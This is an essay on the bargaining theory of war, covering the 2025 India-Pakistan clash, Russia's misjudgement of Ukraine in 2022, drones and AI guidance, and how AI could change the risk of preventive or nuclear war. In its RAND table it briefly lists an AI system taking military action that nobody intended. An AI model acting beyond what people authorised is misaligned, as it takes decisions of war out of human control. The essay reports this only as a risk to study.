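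Both governments claimed success and gave incompatible accounts. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, and later six. Three weeks afterwards, India's chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, acknowledged that India had lost some aircraft but rejected the figure of six. In August the head of the Indian air force said his forces had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft. Pakistan denied losing any. India also credited an automated air-defence network with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles, while Pakistan insisted that its strikes had hit their targets.

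A short clash of this kind could leave two states' expectations further apart than before. Suppose that two equally good air forces each begin by putting their chance of winning at 0.5. Each then loses three aircraft but believes that it shot down five. If each estimates its chance of winning next time as the enemy's share of the eight losses it believes occurred, both arrive at 5/8, or about 0.63. The two estimates now sum to 1.25, up from 1.

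The public claims may exaggerate the disagreement between the two governments. Each knows how many aircraft it lost, and each had reasons to give its public a more favorable account than it gave its generals. They may also have accepted the ceasefire without their estimates having converged. Both states have nuclear weapons and had a great deal to lose from a longer war. In the bargaining model, such high stakes leave room for a settlement even between rivals who disagree widely. The United States and other governments were also pressing them to stop.

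The clash also shows how quickly what a military learns about its enemy can go out of date. Chauhan said that Indian forces had identified a tactical mistake behind their early losses, corrected it and flown again two days later. If he is right, a Pakistani planner who judges the Indian air force by the first night's fighting is missing changes it made before the ceasefire.

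## A case study: Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a plan to win in ten days. By early April its forces had retreated from the area around Kyiv, and the war went on for years. The misjudgement had almost nothing to do with AI, but the case is useful because captured orders, Ukrainian planners' accounts and many published forecasts show what each side got wrong and why. Both armies also came to rely on drones and software, so the later years offer some evidence of how quickly that kind of strength changes.

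### What each side expected

The fullest account of the two sides' plans is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a report for the London defence institute RUSI. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of their data is secret, so they ask readers to treat the report as testimony rather than scholarship. Its account of Russia's plan draws on captured orders, which makes it more reliable than most claims about Russian leaders' thinking.

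Under the plan, missiles and aircraft would destroy Ukraine's air defences and command posts while armoured columns drove towards Kyiv by road, bypassing any resistance. Russia's special services would kill or capture the country's leaders. Only scattered Ukrainian units would remain by the tenth day, and Russia would be ready to annex the country by August. The planners assumed Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops.

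Ukraine was wrong about where the main attack would come. Until days before the invasion, its intelligence services thought the most dangerous possibility was an offensive in the eastern region of Donbas in late February. They thought Russia was more likely to spend months destabilising Ukraine politically and then attack in early summer. They judged the Russian force north of Kyiv too small to take the city and concluded that it was a diversion. Ukraine therefore kept about half its manoeuvre forces in Donbas, where it planned to hold out for six weeks while it mobilised its reserves. Russia ended up with twelve times Ukraine's strength on the main approach to Kyiv.

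Western forecasters mostly expected a quick Russian victory. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, reviewed 181 publications, mainly think-tank reports and press articles, and found remarkable consensus. One analyst thought Russia could devastate the Ukrainian army in the east within 40 minutes. The most senior American military officer reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

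American officials had good intelligence on Russia and no reason to flatter Vladimir Putin, yet they misjudged Ukraine in much the same way as Moscow did. The error therefore cannot have come only from Putin's advisers telling him what he wanted to hear.

In The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland reports the complaint that Cohen and O'Brien wanted to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. He also cites Paul Poast's view that wars are inherently hard to predict. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think that Russia's plan could have succeeded if its forces had carried it out competently. A forecaster who gave Russia a 70 per cent chance of taking Kyiv was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen often. Cohen and O'Brien's case is stronger against the many forecasts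 that were far more certain than that.

### Where the errors came from

In *Why a Settlement in Ukraine Remains Out of Reach*, Sticher treats the invasion as a textbook example of imperfect information. That description covers several mistakes, only some of which involved information Ukraine had hidden.

Anyone who looked could have seen much of Ukraine's strength. Low pay and short contracts had driven many soldiers out of the army since 2014, leaving the country with a large pool of trained veterans. Ukraine also had 1,176 artillery guns to Russia's 2,433, a much smaller gap than talk of overwhelming Russian superiority implied. But Cohen and O'Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports that considered a possible war from Ukraine's side. In a foreword to their study, the historian Hew Strachan adds that British officers who had trained Ukrainian troops wrote reports on their work,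 but officials filed these separately and did not use them in strategic assessments.

Ukraine mainly concealed the location of its forces. It began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion and dispersed its aircraft and air-defence systems in the final hours. In the first two days, Russia struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones.

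Ukraine's statements about its own strength did not help outsiders much in judging it. Its armed forces expressed calm confidence, which one report published just before the invasion called "difficult to understand". But in December 2021, the New York Times had reported that Ukrainian commanders said an invasion would overwhelm them. Ukraine had a reason to send both messages, because it wanted Russia to think it was strong and its Western suppliers to think it needed weapons. A state that depends on allies may therefore find it especially hard to convince a rival of its strength.

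Moscow did not recognise some of its own military's weaknesses, which is a case of self-uncertainty. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told British officers that Russia had reached conventional military parity with the United States. But according to Ukrainian assessments, Russia's air force began the war with fewer than 100 fully trained pilots whose flying practice was up to date. Russian troops had trained largely in scripted exercises, so they had little experience of confusion. Western analysts missed much of this too. Cohen and O'Brien found that these analysts almost never considered how corruption might have affected the Russian army.

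Russia's secrecy about its invasion plan weakened its army. Most units received their orders only about 24 hours before the invasion, so they set out short of fuel, food, ammunition and maps, and many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons. Holmes warns that forces use a weapon badly if they have not practised with it, and the same is true of a plan. But the secrecy also helped to deceive Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence services intercepted communications from Russian troops north of Kyiv, found that they did not expect to fight, and took this as further evidence that the threat to the capital was a bluff.

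Moscow also misjudged Ukrainian resolve. Surveys by its security service, the FSB, suggested that Ukrainians were politically apathetic and distrusted their leaders. In the first days of the invasion, Russian commanders sent personal messages to Ukrainian generals urging them to surrender. Moscow also misread the West. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, Western governments dismissed the threat because the force lacked the support units it would need for an invasion. The Kremlin concluded that it could add those units faster than the West could react.

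Finally, few people could challenge the plan. A very small group drew it up, and even deputy heads of branches in the general staff did not know of it until days before the invasion. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that an independent team had tested it. They also describe a culture in which officers blame others for failures because they fear punishment, though their evidence for this comes mainly from the war itself. In Davis's model, an intelligence agency misleads the leader because it wants a war, whereas the Russian case looks more like a shared failure to ask what would happen if the assumptions were wrong.

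These errors affected Russia's estimates of both its odds of winning and the cost of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia's true chance of victory was 0.6 and that war would cost it 0.3 of the value of what it wanted, but that Moscow believed its chance was 0.9 and its cost 0.05. Suppose also that Ukraine correctly put its own chance at 0.4, and that it valued its independence so highly that war would cost it only 0.1 of that value.

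| What Moscow gets right | Russia's minimum demand | Ukraine's minimum demand | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the odds nor the cost | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | no deal |
| The odds only | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | deal possible |
| The cost only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | deal possible |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | deal possible |

In this example, correcting either mistake would have made a settlement possible. A government that expects AI to keep the costs of war low could make the second mistake even if it judged its rival's forces accurately.

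### Why the published warnings did not prevent the war

From late 2021 the United States detected signs of a coming attack and, unusually, published much of what it knew. According to Strachan, the purpose was partly to deter Russia and partly to build Western resolve. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, call it a unique case study in the use of warning intelligence.

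The American warnings before the invasion were about Russia's intentions, which Moscow already knew. Moscow lacked an accurate estimate of how well Ukraine would fight, and Washington could not supply one because it also underestimated Ukraine. If anything, American forecasts that Kyiv would fall within days would have confirmed the Kremlin's own estimate. The failure of the warnings therefore does not show that sharing information cannot prevent wars.

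The public American warnings might still have deterred Russia by depriving it of surprise, but Ukraine did not fully believe them. American intelligence indicated that Kyiv was the main target, while Ukraine's own intercepts suggested that the soldiers nearby were not preparing for a war. Ukraine ordered its forces to redeploy only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were not in position when it began. Russia therefore kept much of the benefit of surprise.

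A more accurate American forecast might not have changed Moscow's mind either, because a government that supports Ukraine has reason to say that Ukraine is strong. Supplying more weapons would have been a costlier signal and would also have strengthened Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine's chances held back such aid, since some analysts thought Ukraine would lose before the weapons could make a difference. Rutland points out that Washington had other reasons for caution, including a fear that Russia would capture advanced weapons.

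### Fear of Ukraine's future and Putin's aims

The main rival explanation is that Russia attacked because it expected its position to get worse. Ukraine's army had improved since 2014 with Western training, and its ties to NATO could have grown closer. Bradley Smith (2024) applies the commitment problem to both countries' decisions before the invasion. He argues that this reasoning also shows flaws in the claim that NATO provoked Russia.

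A simpler explanation is that Putin wanted to control Ukraine. In a July 2021 essay, he described Ukrainians and Russians as parts of one civilisation divided by historical mistakes. *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War* (Rosa and Benati, 2025) objects that his wishes cannot explain the war on their own, because war requires both sides to be determined to stop negotiating. That is a fair point, but a leader who wants to end another state's independence leaves that state little to bargain over. The Brussels School of Governance's *Bargaining with Blood* says both sides regard Ukrainian sovereignty as indivisible.

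These explanations are all compatible with misjudgement. Suppose Russia feared that its bargaining position would worsen by 0.2 of the prize. A war that cost it 0.05 would look worth fighting to prevent that loss, but one that cost 0.3 would not. Fear about the future could then explain why Russia considered war, while misjudgement explains why it expected the cost to be low enough to justify fighting.

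Russia's invasion plan suggests that misjudgement was important. Russia sent about 175,000 troops to attack along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres and made no provision for failure. A government that expected a hard war and saw no alternative would probably have planned differently. But better information would not necessarily have led to peace, because a Kremlin that understood Ukraine's strength might have mobilised more troops and attacked later.

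### Why the war outlasted the mistake

By April 2022 Moscow knew that Ukraine would fight and that the Russian army could not take Kyiv quickly. If misjudgement had been the only obstacle, the two governments should have been able to settle then. In Istanbul in March they had discussed Ukrainian neutrality in return for security guarantees, but the talks broke down that spring. They did not hold direct peace talks again until May 2025.

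A commitment problem explains this delay better than Moscow's original misjudgement does. Russia had broken the security assurances it gave Ukraine in 1994, when Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to peace talks that emerged from The Insider's interviews with game theorists was that nothing could bind Russia to an agreement. This fits Weisiger's view that very long wars usually have causes other than overconfidence.

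New disagreements about strength could also have replaced the old one. Ukraine matched Russia's artillery for the first month and a half, then ran short of ammunition. By June Russia was firing ten times as much, so an accurate estimate from March would have been badly wrong, even though no software had changed. The balance shifted again when Ukraine's long-range weapons began to threaten Russian supply lines. Much depended on how many weapons Western governments would send, which neither side could predict with confidence.

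Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in September 2022, and at the end of that month Russia declared that it had annexed four other Ukrainian regions, including land it did not control. A simple account of learning would have suggested smaller demands, since in Slantchev's model of convergence a state that loses ground can demand less.

The political scientist Hein Goemans's theory fits this better. A leader who fears losing his power or his freedom after even a modest defeat may keep fighting for a victory large enough to protect him. Small Wars Journal's *Exploring War Termination in the Russo-Ukraine War* (2025) applies Goemans's theory to Ukraine and argues that battlefield results changed the sides' war aims, worsened the commitment problem and combined with domestic politics to prevent peace. But Putin may instead have intended the annexations as a costly signal of resolve,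 since they made it harder for him to give the regions back.

### Drones, jamming and AI guidance

In the first months of the war, drones mainly found targets for artillery. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that 90 per cent of the drones used were eventually lost, and that jamming was the main defence against them. From 2023 both armies used large numbers of small drones carrying explosives, which pilots steered into targets using a video feed. These drones depended on a radio link, so each side kept changing its frequencies and adjusting its jammers in response to the other.

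In 2024 Russia began using many drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine introduced its own versions within months. Both sides hung nets over important roads to stop the drones.

AI guidance is another way to counter jamming. The pilot selects a target, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an attacker needs on average five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two guided ones. The estimate may be too high for difficult conditions, and in 2025 human pilots still steered most drones all the way to the target.

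If the estimate is roughly right, a rival that judged a drone unit by its results before such an upgrade could think it several times less effective than it is. A rival could just as easily overestimate a weapon by relying on its early results. American Excalibur artillery shells, which use satellite navigation, were very accurate when Ukraine first received them. After months of Russian jamming, fewer than one in ten hit its target, according to Ukrainian assessments that became public in 2024.

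AI has also helped both armies search drone video for vehicles and other targets. Its effect on the balance between them is hard to isolate, because it arrived along with more drones, new jammers and new tactics. The front moved little despite these changes, and Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Each side seems to have copied or countered the other's innovations too quickly for either to gain a decisive advantage.

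This makes it hard to attribute the war's length to outdated evidence about weapons. By 2025 both governments also had years of evidence about each other's factories, recruitment and willingness to accept losses, and these factors probably mattered more to the outcome than any one guidance system.

The two sides' territorial demands moved somewhat closer. In late 2022 Ukraine insisted on a full Russian withdrawal, but in 2025 it was willing to accept a ceasefire along the existing front line. In June 2024 Putin demanded that Ukraine leave all four regions that Russia claimed. By August 2025, according to press reports, he was prepared to freeze the line in two of them if Ukraine gave up the rest of Donetsk and Luhansk. The remaining gap was large, and the two sides also disagreed about how to protect Ukraine from another attack. It is also unclear whether learning caused the movement, since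 both countries were under American pressure and had suffered enormous losses.

### What the case can teach about AI

Analysts in 2022 counted weapons and gave too little weight to how well people could use them. Ukraine directed its artillery with a system called Kropyva, and Cohen and O'Brien report that improvements in its use cut units' deployment time by 80 per cent. Kropyva was not an AI weapon, but like AI it makes military power harder to assess, because a count of guns does not include it.

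On that count, Ukraine had 33 per cent of the two sides' combined artillery guns. If better software and training had made each Ukrainian gun as effective as two Russian guns, Ukraine's share of effective artillery would have been 49 per cent. The true gain is unknown, and Russia's poor coordination also helped Ukraine keep pace in the first weeks. Still, an analyst who ignored the software could have mistaken a nearly even contest for a lopsided one.

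More data would not necessarily have corrected the error. Strachan warns against expecting too much from AI that interprets large amounts of intelligence, because Western governments already had unusually good information in 2022 but still misjudged both armies. An AI system relying on the same equipment counts would probably have made the same mistake, perhaps with more apparent precision.

The Russian air campaign illustrates a related problem with combat data. Russian commanders tended to assume that a strike had succeeded unless they had clear evidence that it had failed. Ukrainian forces exploited this by photographing damaged aircraft hangars and printing the images on large sheets. They then cleared the rubble and hid working aircraft under the sheets, so Russian observers would see the same wreckage as before. Software trained on the resulting strike reports would have overestimated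 Russia's success, and its forecasts would have given Russian leaders further reason for confidence.

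## Objections: is private information the main cause of war?

Moscow's mistakes help explain why Russia invaded Ukraine, but not why the war went on for years after those mistakes had become obvious. Critics of the private-information account find the same problem in other wars. Some accept the bargaining model but think commitment problems cause more wars than private information does. Others doubt that leaders reason as the model assumes.

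### Long wars and well-informed enemies

Powell built one of the leading models of learning during war, but in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) he argued that information problems are a poor explanation for long wars. Both sides learn more about their relative strength with each year of fighting, so their uncertainty should end well before a long war does. He also thought the information account was odd when applied to some cases. It would imply that Britain fought Germany in 1939 because it was unsure what Hitler would accept. In Powell's reading, Britain was unsure for much of the 1930s, when it made concessions, and went to war once it had concluded that concessions would not satisfy Hitler.

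However, most wars are not long. Weisiger found that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly. Private information could therefore cause many wars even if it explains little about the longest and most destructive ones.

AI might weaken Powell's objection, since software updates can create new uncertainty as fast as fighting removes the old. But in the swarm example, this kept the two sides from ever agreeing only when updates were frequent and made much of the earlier evidence useless. If two armies with AI fought for five years, a commitment problem would still be a more likely reason than private information.

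### Predicting wars that depend on secrets

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the private information explanation is hard to test. If both states know that one has twice as many aircraft, they can account for this in a settlement. Only something that one of them doesn't know can then cause a war, and a researcher with public data usually doesn't know it either. The cause of war therefore ends up in the error term, the part of the outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.

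This is a stronger objection to predicting individual wars than to comparing how often wars occur. In the drone example, S's low offer leads to war with probability 0.6. An observer who knows only what S knows can't say whether a particular crisis will end in war, because that depends on whether the drones work, but could still expect about 60 wars in 100 such crises. Gartzke himself later compared rates this way in a study of satellites he wrote with Early. Historians also sometimes learn the secrets afterwards, as they did with secret alliances.

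The argument implies that public rankings of national AI strength should be poor predictors of which countries will fight. Finding no link between such rankings and war would therefore not show that AI secrets are harmless.

### Experts who see the same evidence

Fearon assumes that rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate. Kirshner (2000), in *Rationalist Explanations for War?*, doubts that real experts with the same information do. If he is right, two general staffs could be mutually optimistic even if neither hid anything, as in the swarm example.

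A defender of Fearon can answer that experts rarely have exactly the same information, and that they sometimes agree. For example, Western forecasters showed a remarkable consensus before Russia invaded Ukraine, though they were wrong.

Kirshner's doubt seems especially strong for AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 2017 survey that asked AI researchers when an algorithm could do mathematical research. The average answer was about 45 years, but individual answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. The forecasts are old, but they show how widely specialists can disagree after reading much the same literature. A military staff would have less evidence when judging a weapon that nobody had used in war. To the extent that two staffs with the same information would still disagree, sharing information about AI would do less to prevent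 war than Fearon's theory suggests.

### The Iraq War as a test

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake tests the theory on the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The case should suit it well, because the United States was uncertain about Iraq's weapons and feared what Iraq might do with them later. Lake finds that the theory partly explains the war but leaves important gaps.

The basic model has only two players, but Saddam Hussein had reason to convince Washington that he had disarmed while keeping Iran and his opponents at home in doubt. The model also doesn't explain why both governments held on to mistaken beliefs despite evidence against them. The American government also badly underestimated what it would cost to govern Iraq after winning.

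Theorists can add a third player to bargaining models fairly easily. Saddam's ambiguity still came from an incentive to misrepresent, but he was addressing several audiences. The failure to learn is harder to fit into these models, because their rational players revise their beliefs whenever they receive relevant evidence.

The costs of occupation may matter most in wars fought with AI. Better targeting and cheaper drones could help an army defeat another army, but would help much less in governing a hostile population. A leader who judged the cost of war by the price of the machines could underestimate the cost of occupation, as Washington did, even with an accurate estimate of the chance of winning.

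### Biased leaders and leaders who do not pay

Psychological accounts hold that leaders overrate their own side whether or not anyone is hiding information. Experiments support this. Private information still matters, however, because it can create a manageable disagreement that overconfidence then makes too large to settle.

Horowitz expects this bias to change as armed forces gain experience with AI. In his model, users first trust a new technology too much. After failures they trust it too little, even though it is still improving, and eventually their expectations match its performance. His example of too much trust is the 2003 friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot missile system. His example of too little is Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles.

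Trusting one's own AI too much encourages mutual optimism, so a military technology should be most dangerous in its early years, when hopes for it tend to be excessive. Horowitz notes that some technologies skip this period, but rapid progress might prolong it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that even people who seem to be acting reasonably are more likely to make big errors when technology changes quickly and they have no similar situations to learn from.

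Domestic explanations of war focus on leaders who can start wars without bearing the costs. Suppose war would cost each country 0.2 of the territory in dispute, but A's leader bears only a quarter of his country's cost. The bargaining range then narrows from 0.4 to 0.25. If he also thinks a war would keep him in power, and values that at 0.3 of the territory, he would demand at least p + 0.25. B would concede at most p + 0.2, so no deal is possible even though both sides know p.

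AI could help leaders avoid the costs of war, since a government that loses fewer soldiers has less opposition to fear at home. Horowitz adds that autocrats often distrust their own armed forces, and that AI could let a small group of loyal operators do work that once required many soldiers. A ruler who no longer depended on unwilling troops would have one less reason to avoid war. More openness about weapons would not change either of these effects.

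### A shift in power that both sides can see

Some writers on AI think commitment problems will raise the risk of war more than hidden capabilities will. A state with a decisive lead in AI could break its earlier promises, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Its rival might therefore attack before the lead became decisive.

Suppose states A and B divide a territory today and will divide it again in five years. The territory is worth 1 in each period, and a war today would decide who holds it in both periods. Each side loses 0.1 from a war, whenever it happens. B would win today with probability 0.8, but A's AI programme will reduce this to 0.2 in five years. Both states know all these figures.

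War today is worth 1.5 to B (0.8 times 2, less the cost of 0.1). To keep the peace, A can offer B at most the whole territory for the first period, which is worth 1. But in five years A could get 0.7 by fighting (0.8 less the cost), so it will not leave B more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to B, so B attacks.

A settlement would be possible if the shift were small enough or war costly enough. If B's chance would fall only to 0.5, A could leave B 0.6 in the second period, and peace would be worth up to 1.6 to B. If the shift stayed the same but war cost each side 0.3, fighting today would be worth 1.3 to B and peace up to 1.5.

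Better information does not remove B's motive to attack, and it could create one. If B expected its chance of winning to fall only to 0.5, it would settle. An accurate report that its chance would fall to 0.2 would lead it to attack instead.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of such an attack is greatest when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks that using force to prevent the shift would be worth the losses. Clark (2025) points out in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that this creates a problem for people who work on AI policy. They would normally want to tell leaders how powerful the technology may become, but leaders who believed them might be more willing to attack.

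The condition that force must be cost-effective is hard to meet. In the example, a war settles the matter for good, but a raid on data centres might only delay A's programme, since A could rebuild them and might have copies of its models elsewhere. B would then have fought a war and still faced the same shift a few years later.

### When the shift itself is hidden

The last example also assumes that A cannot stop its own rise. That may be true of economic growth, but a government chooses whether to start a secret weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) shows that peace then depends on whether a rival can detect the investment. If it can, the threat of attack deters the investment. If it might not, the state is tempted to arm before its rival can respond, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

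A simplified version of their argument uses the same figures, but now A chooses whether to build the AI system, at a cost of 0.3. If there is no war, the two states divide the territory in each period according to their current chances of winning. B receives:

| B's choice | A is not building the system | A is building the system |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Attack | 1.5 | 1.5 |

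If B can see whether A is building the system, it attacks only if A builds. A gets 0.4 from peace if it doesn't build. If it does, the 0.3 it can expect from war only covers the cost of the system, leaving it with nothing. A therefore doesn't build, and full information prevents war, unlike in the previous example.

If B cannot see whether A is building, A cannot always refrain, because B would then never attack and A could gain by building in secret. A also cannot always build, because B would then always attack. In equilibrium, A builds with probability one-sixth and B attacks half the time, so five out of six attacks hit an A that was not building. If war cost B only 0.05, A would build with probability one-twelfth, and 11 out of 12 attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro find in their full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that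 is not arming. They illustrate this with the invasion of Iraq, which fills part of the gap that Lake identified.

AI combines both situations. A government decides whether to fund a secret military project, and openness about such projects could help keep the peace. But private companies also improve their models for commercial reasons, which raises a country's potential strength whatever its government intends. Even a rival that could see every data centre and test result might still fear where that progress would lead.

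The distinction also bears on a proposal by Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), under which great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's project to achieve dominance in AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the threat should work best against projects that a rival can reliably detect. If projects can be hidden, the threat could lead to attacks on states that have no such project.

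In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into protecting the projects, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can work against each other. For example, concealing a facility makes it harder to hit but gives the rival more reason to be suspicious of what is inside. It is also hard to credibly threaten retaliation for sabotage or a cyberattack that the victim cannot trace.

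### What nuclear weapons change

Both mechanisms are weaker when war would be extremely costly. If the combined costs exceed the value of everything in dispute, even two states that are each certain of winning could find a deal they both prefer to war.

Fearon argues in his essay in the same collection that artificial general intelligence is unlikely to change this for nuclear powers. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is about 2 per cent of China's and 7 per cent of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to build a far larger economy and army still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

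To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon has doubts about the first strike, and he points out that a rival could get around a missile defence, for example by smuggling weapons into the country in advance or hiding them on the seabed. Russia's concern about American missile defence has already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances. Fearon concludes that AI-enabled dominance is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks. He worries more about terrorists using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

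Nuclear weapons also change which secrets matter. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of disaster. In a nuclear crisis, how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength. A hidden drone force would therefore matter less than hidden resolve.

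Even with this protection, nuclear states can fight below the nuclear threshold, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025, and misjudge each other's drones or air defences. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally do not have the protection.

A state's willingness to take risks with AI also depends on what its government believes about its own weapons. Horowitz argues that states confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back have little reason to take such risks. Less confident states may be more tempted to automate early warning or to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan could be among the less confident states, and sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear systems as a possible example.

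Horowitz doubts that AI will soon expose these nuclear forces. An attacker would have to track mobile missile launchers across a large country, send their positions to its own weapons and hit them all before they moved. Finding submarines would require huge numbers of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. But a government that cannot see its rival's tracking software may come to think its own secure force is vulnerable, even if the software does not work. Hidden AI capabilities could therefore matter even between nuclear powers. Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about the overall effect.

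### How likely AI is to cause a major war

The RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak (2025) assess a wider range of dangers in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. RAND's summary of the article lists six paths, which fit into the bargaining theory in different ways:

| Path to war | Place in the bargaining theory |
|---|---|
| AI gives a state an advantage that tempts it to attack | Leads to better terms if the rival recognises the advantage, and to a risk of war if it does not |
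| A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage | Commitment problem |
| AI makes aggression cheaper | Narrower bargaining range |
| Economic and social upheaval leads rulers to seek a foreign enemy | Leaders who gain personally from war |
| An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | Outside the basic model, in which leaders choose war |
| AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice | Mistaken estimates of strength or cost |

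Private information is not a separate path, though it could contribute to several of them, most directly to the first.

The researchers think these scenarios are unlikely to directly trigger a major war, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. Horowitz describes an example of human oversight from 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Someone who trusted the system more might have passed on the warning.

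RAND's conclusion is a reasoned judgement, and the opposing case has no firmer evidence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that claims about AI's destabilising effects rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames designed to illustrate ideas rather than test them. The restraints RAND relies on have helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they have not yet been tested in a crisis where a nuclear power believed its weapons were about to be made useless by a rival's AI.
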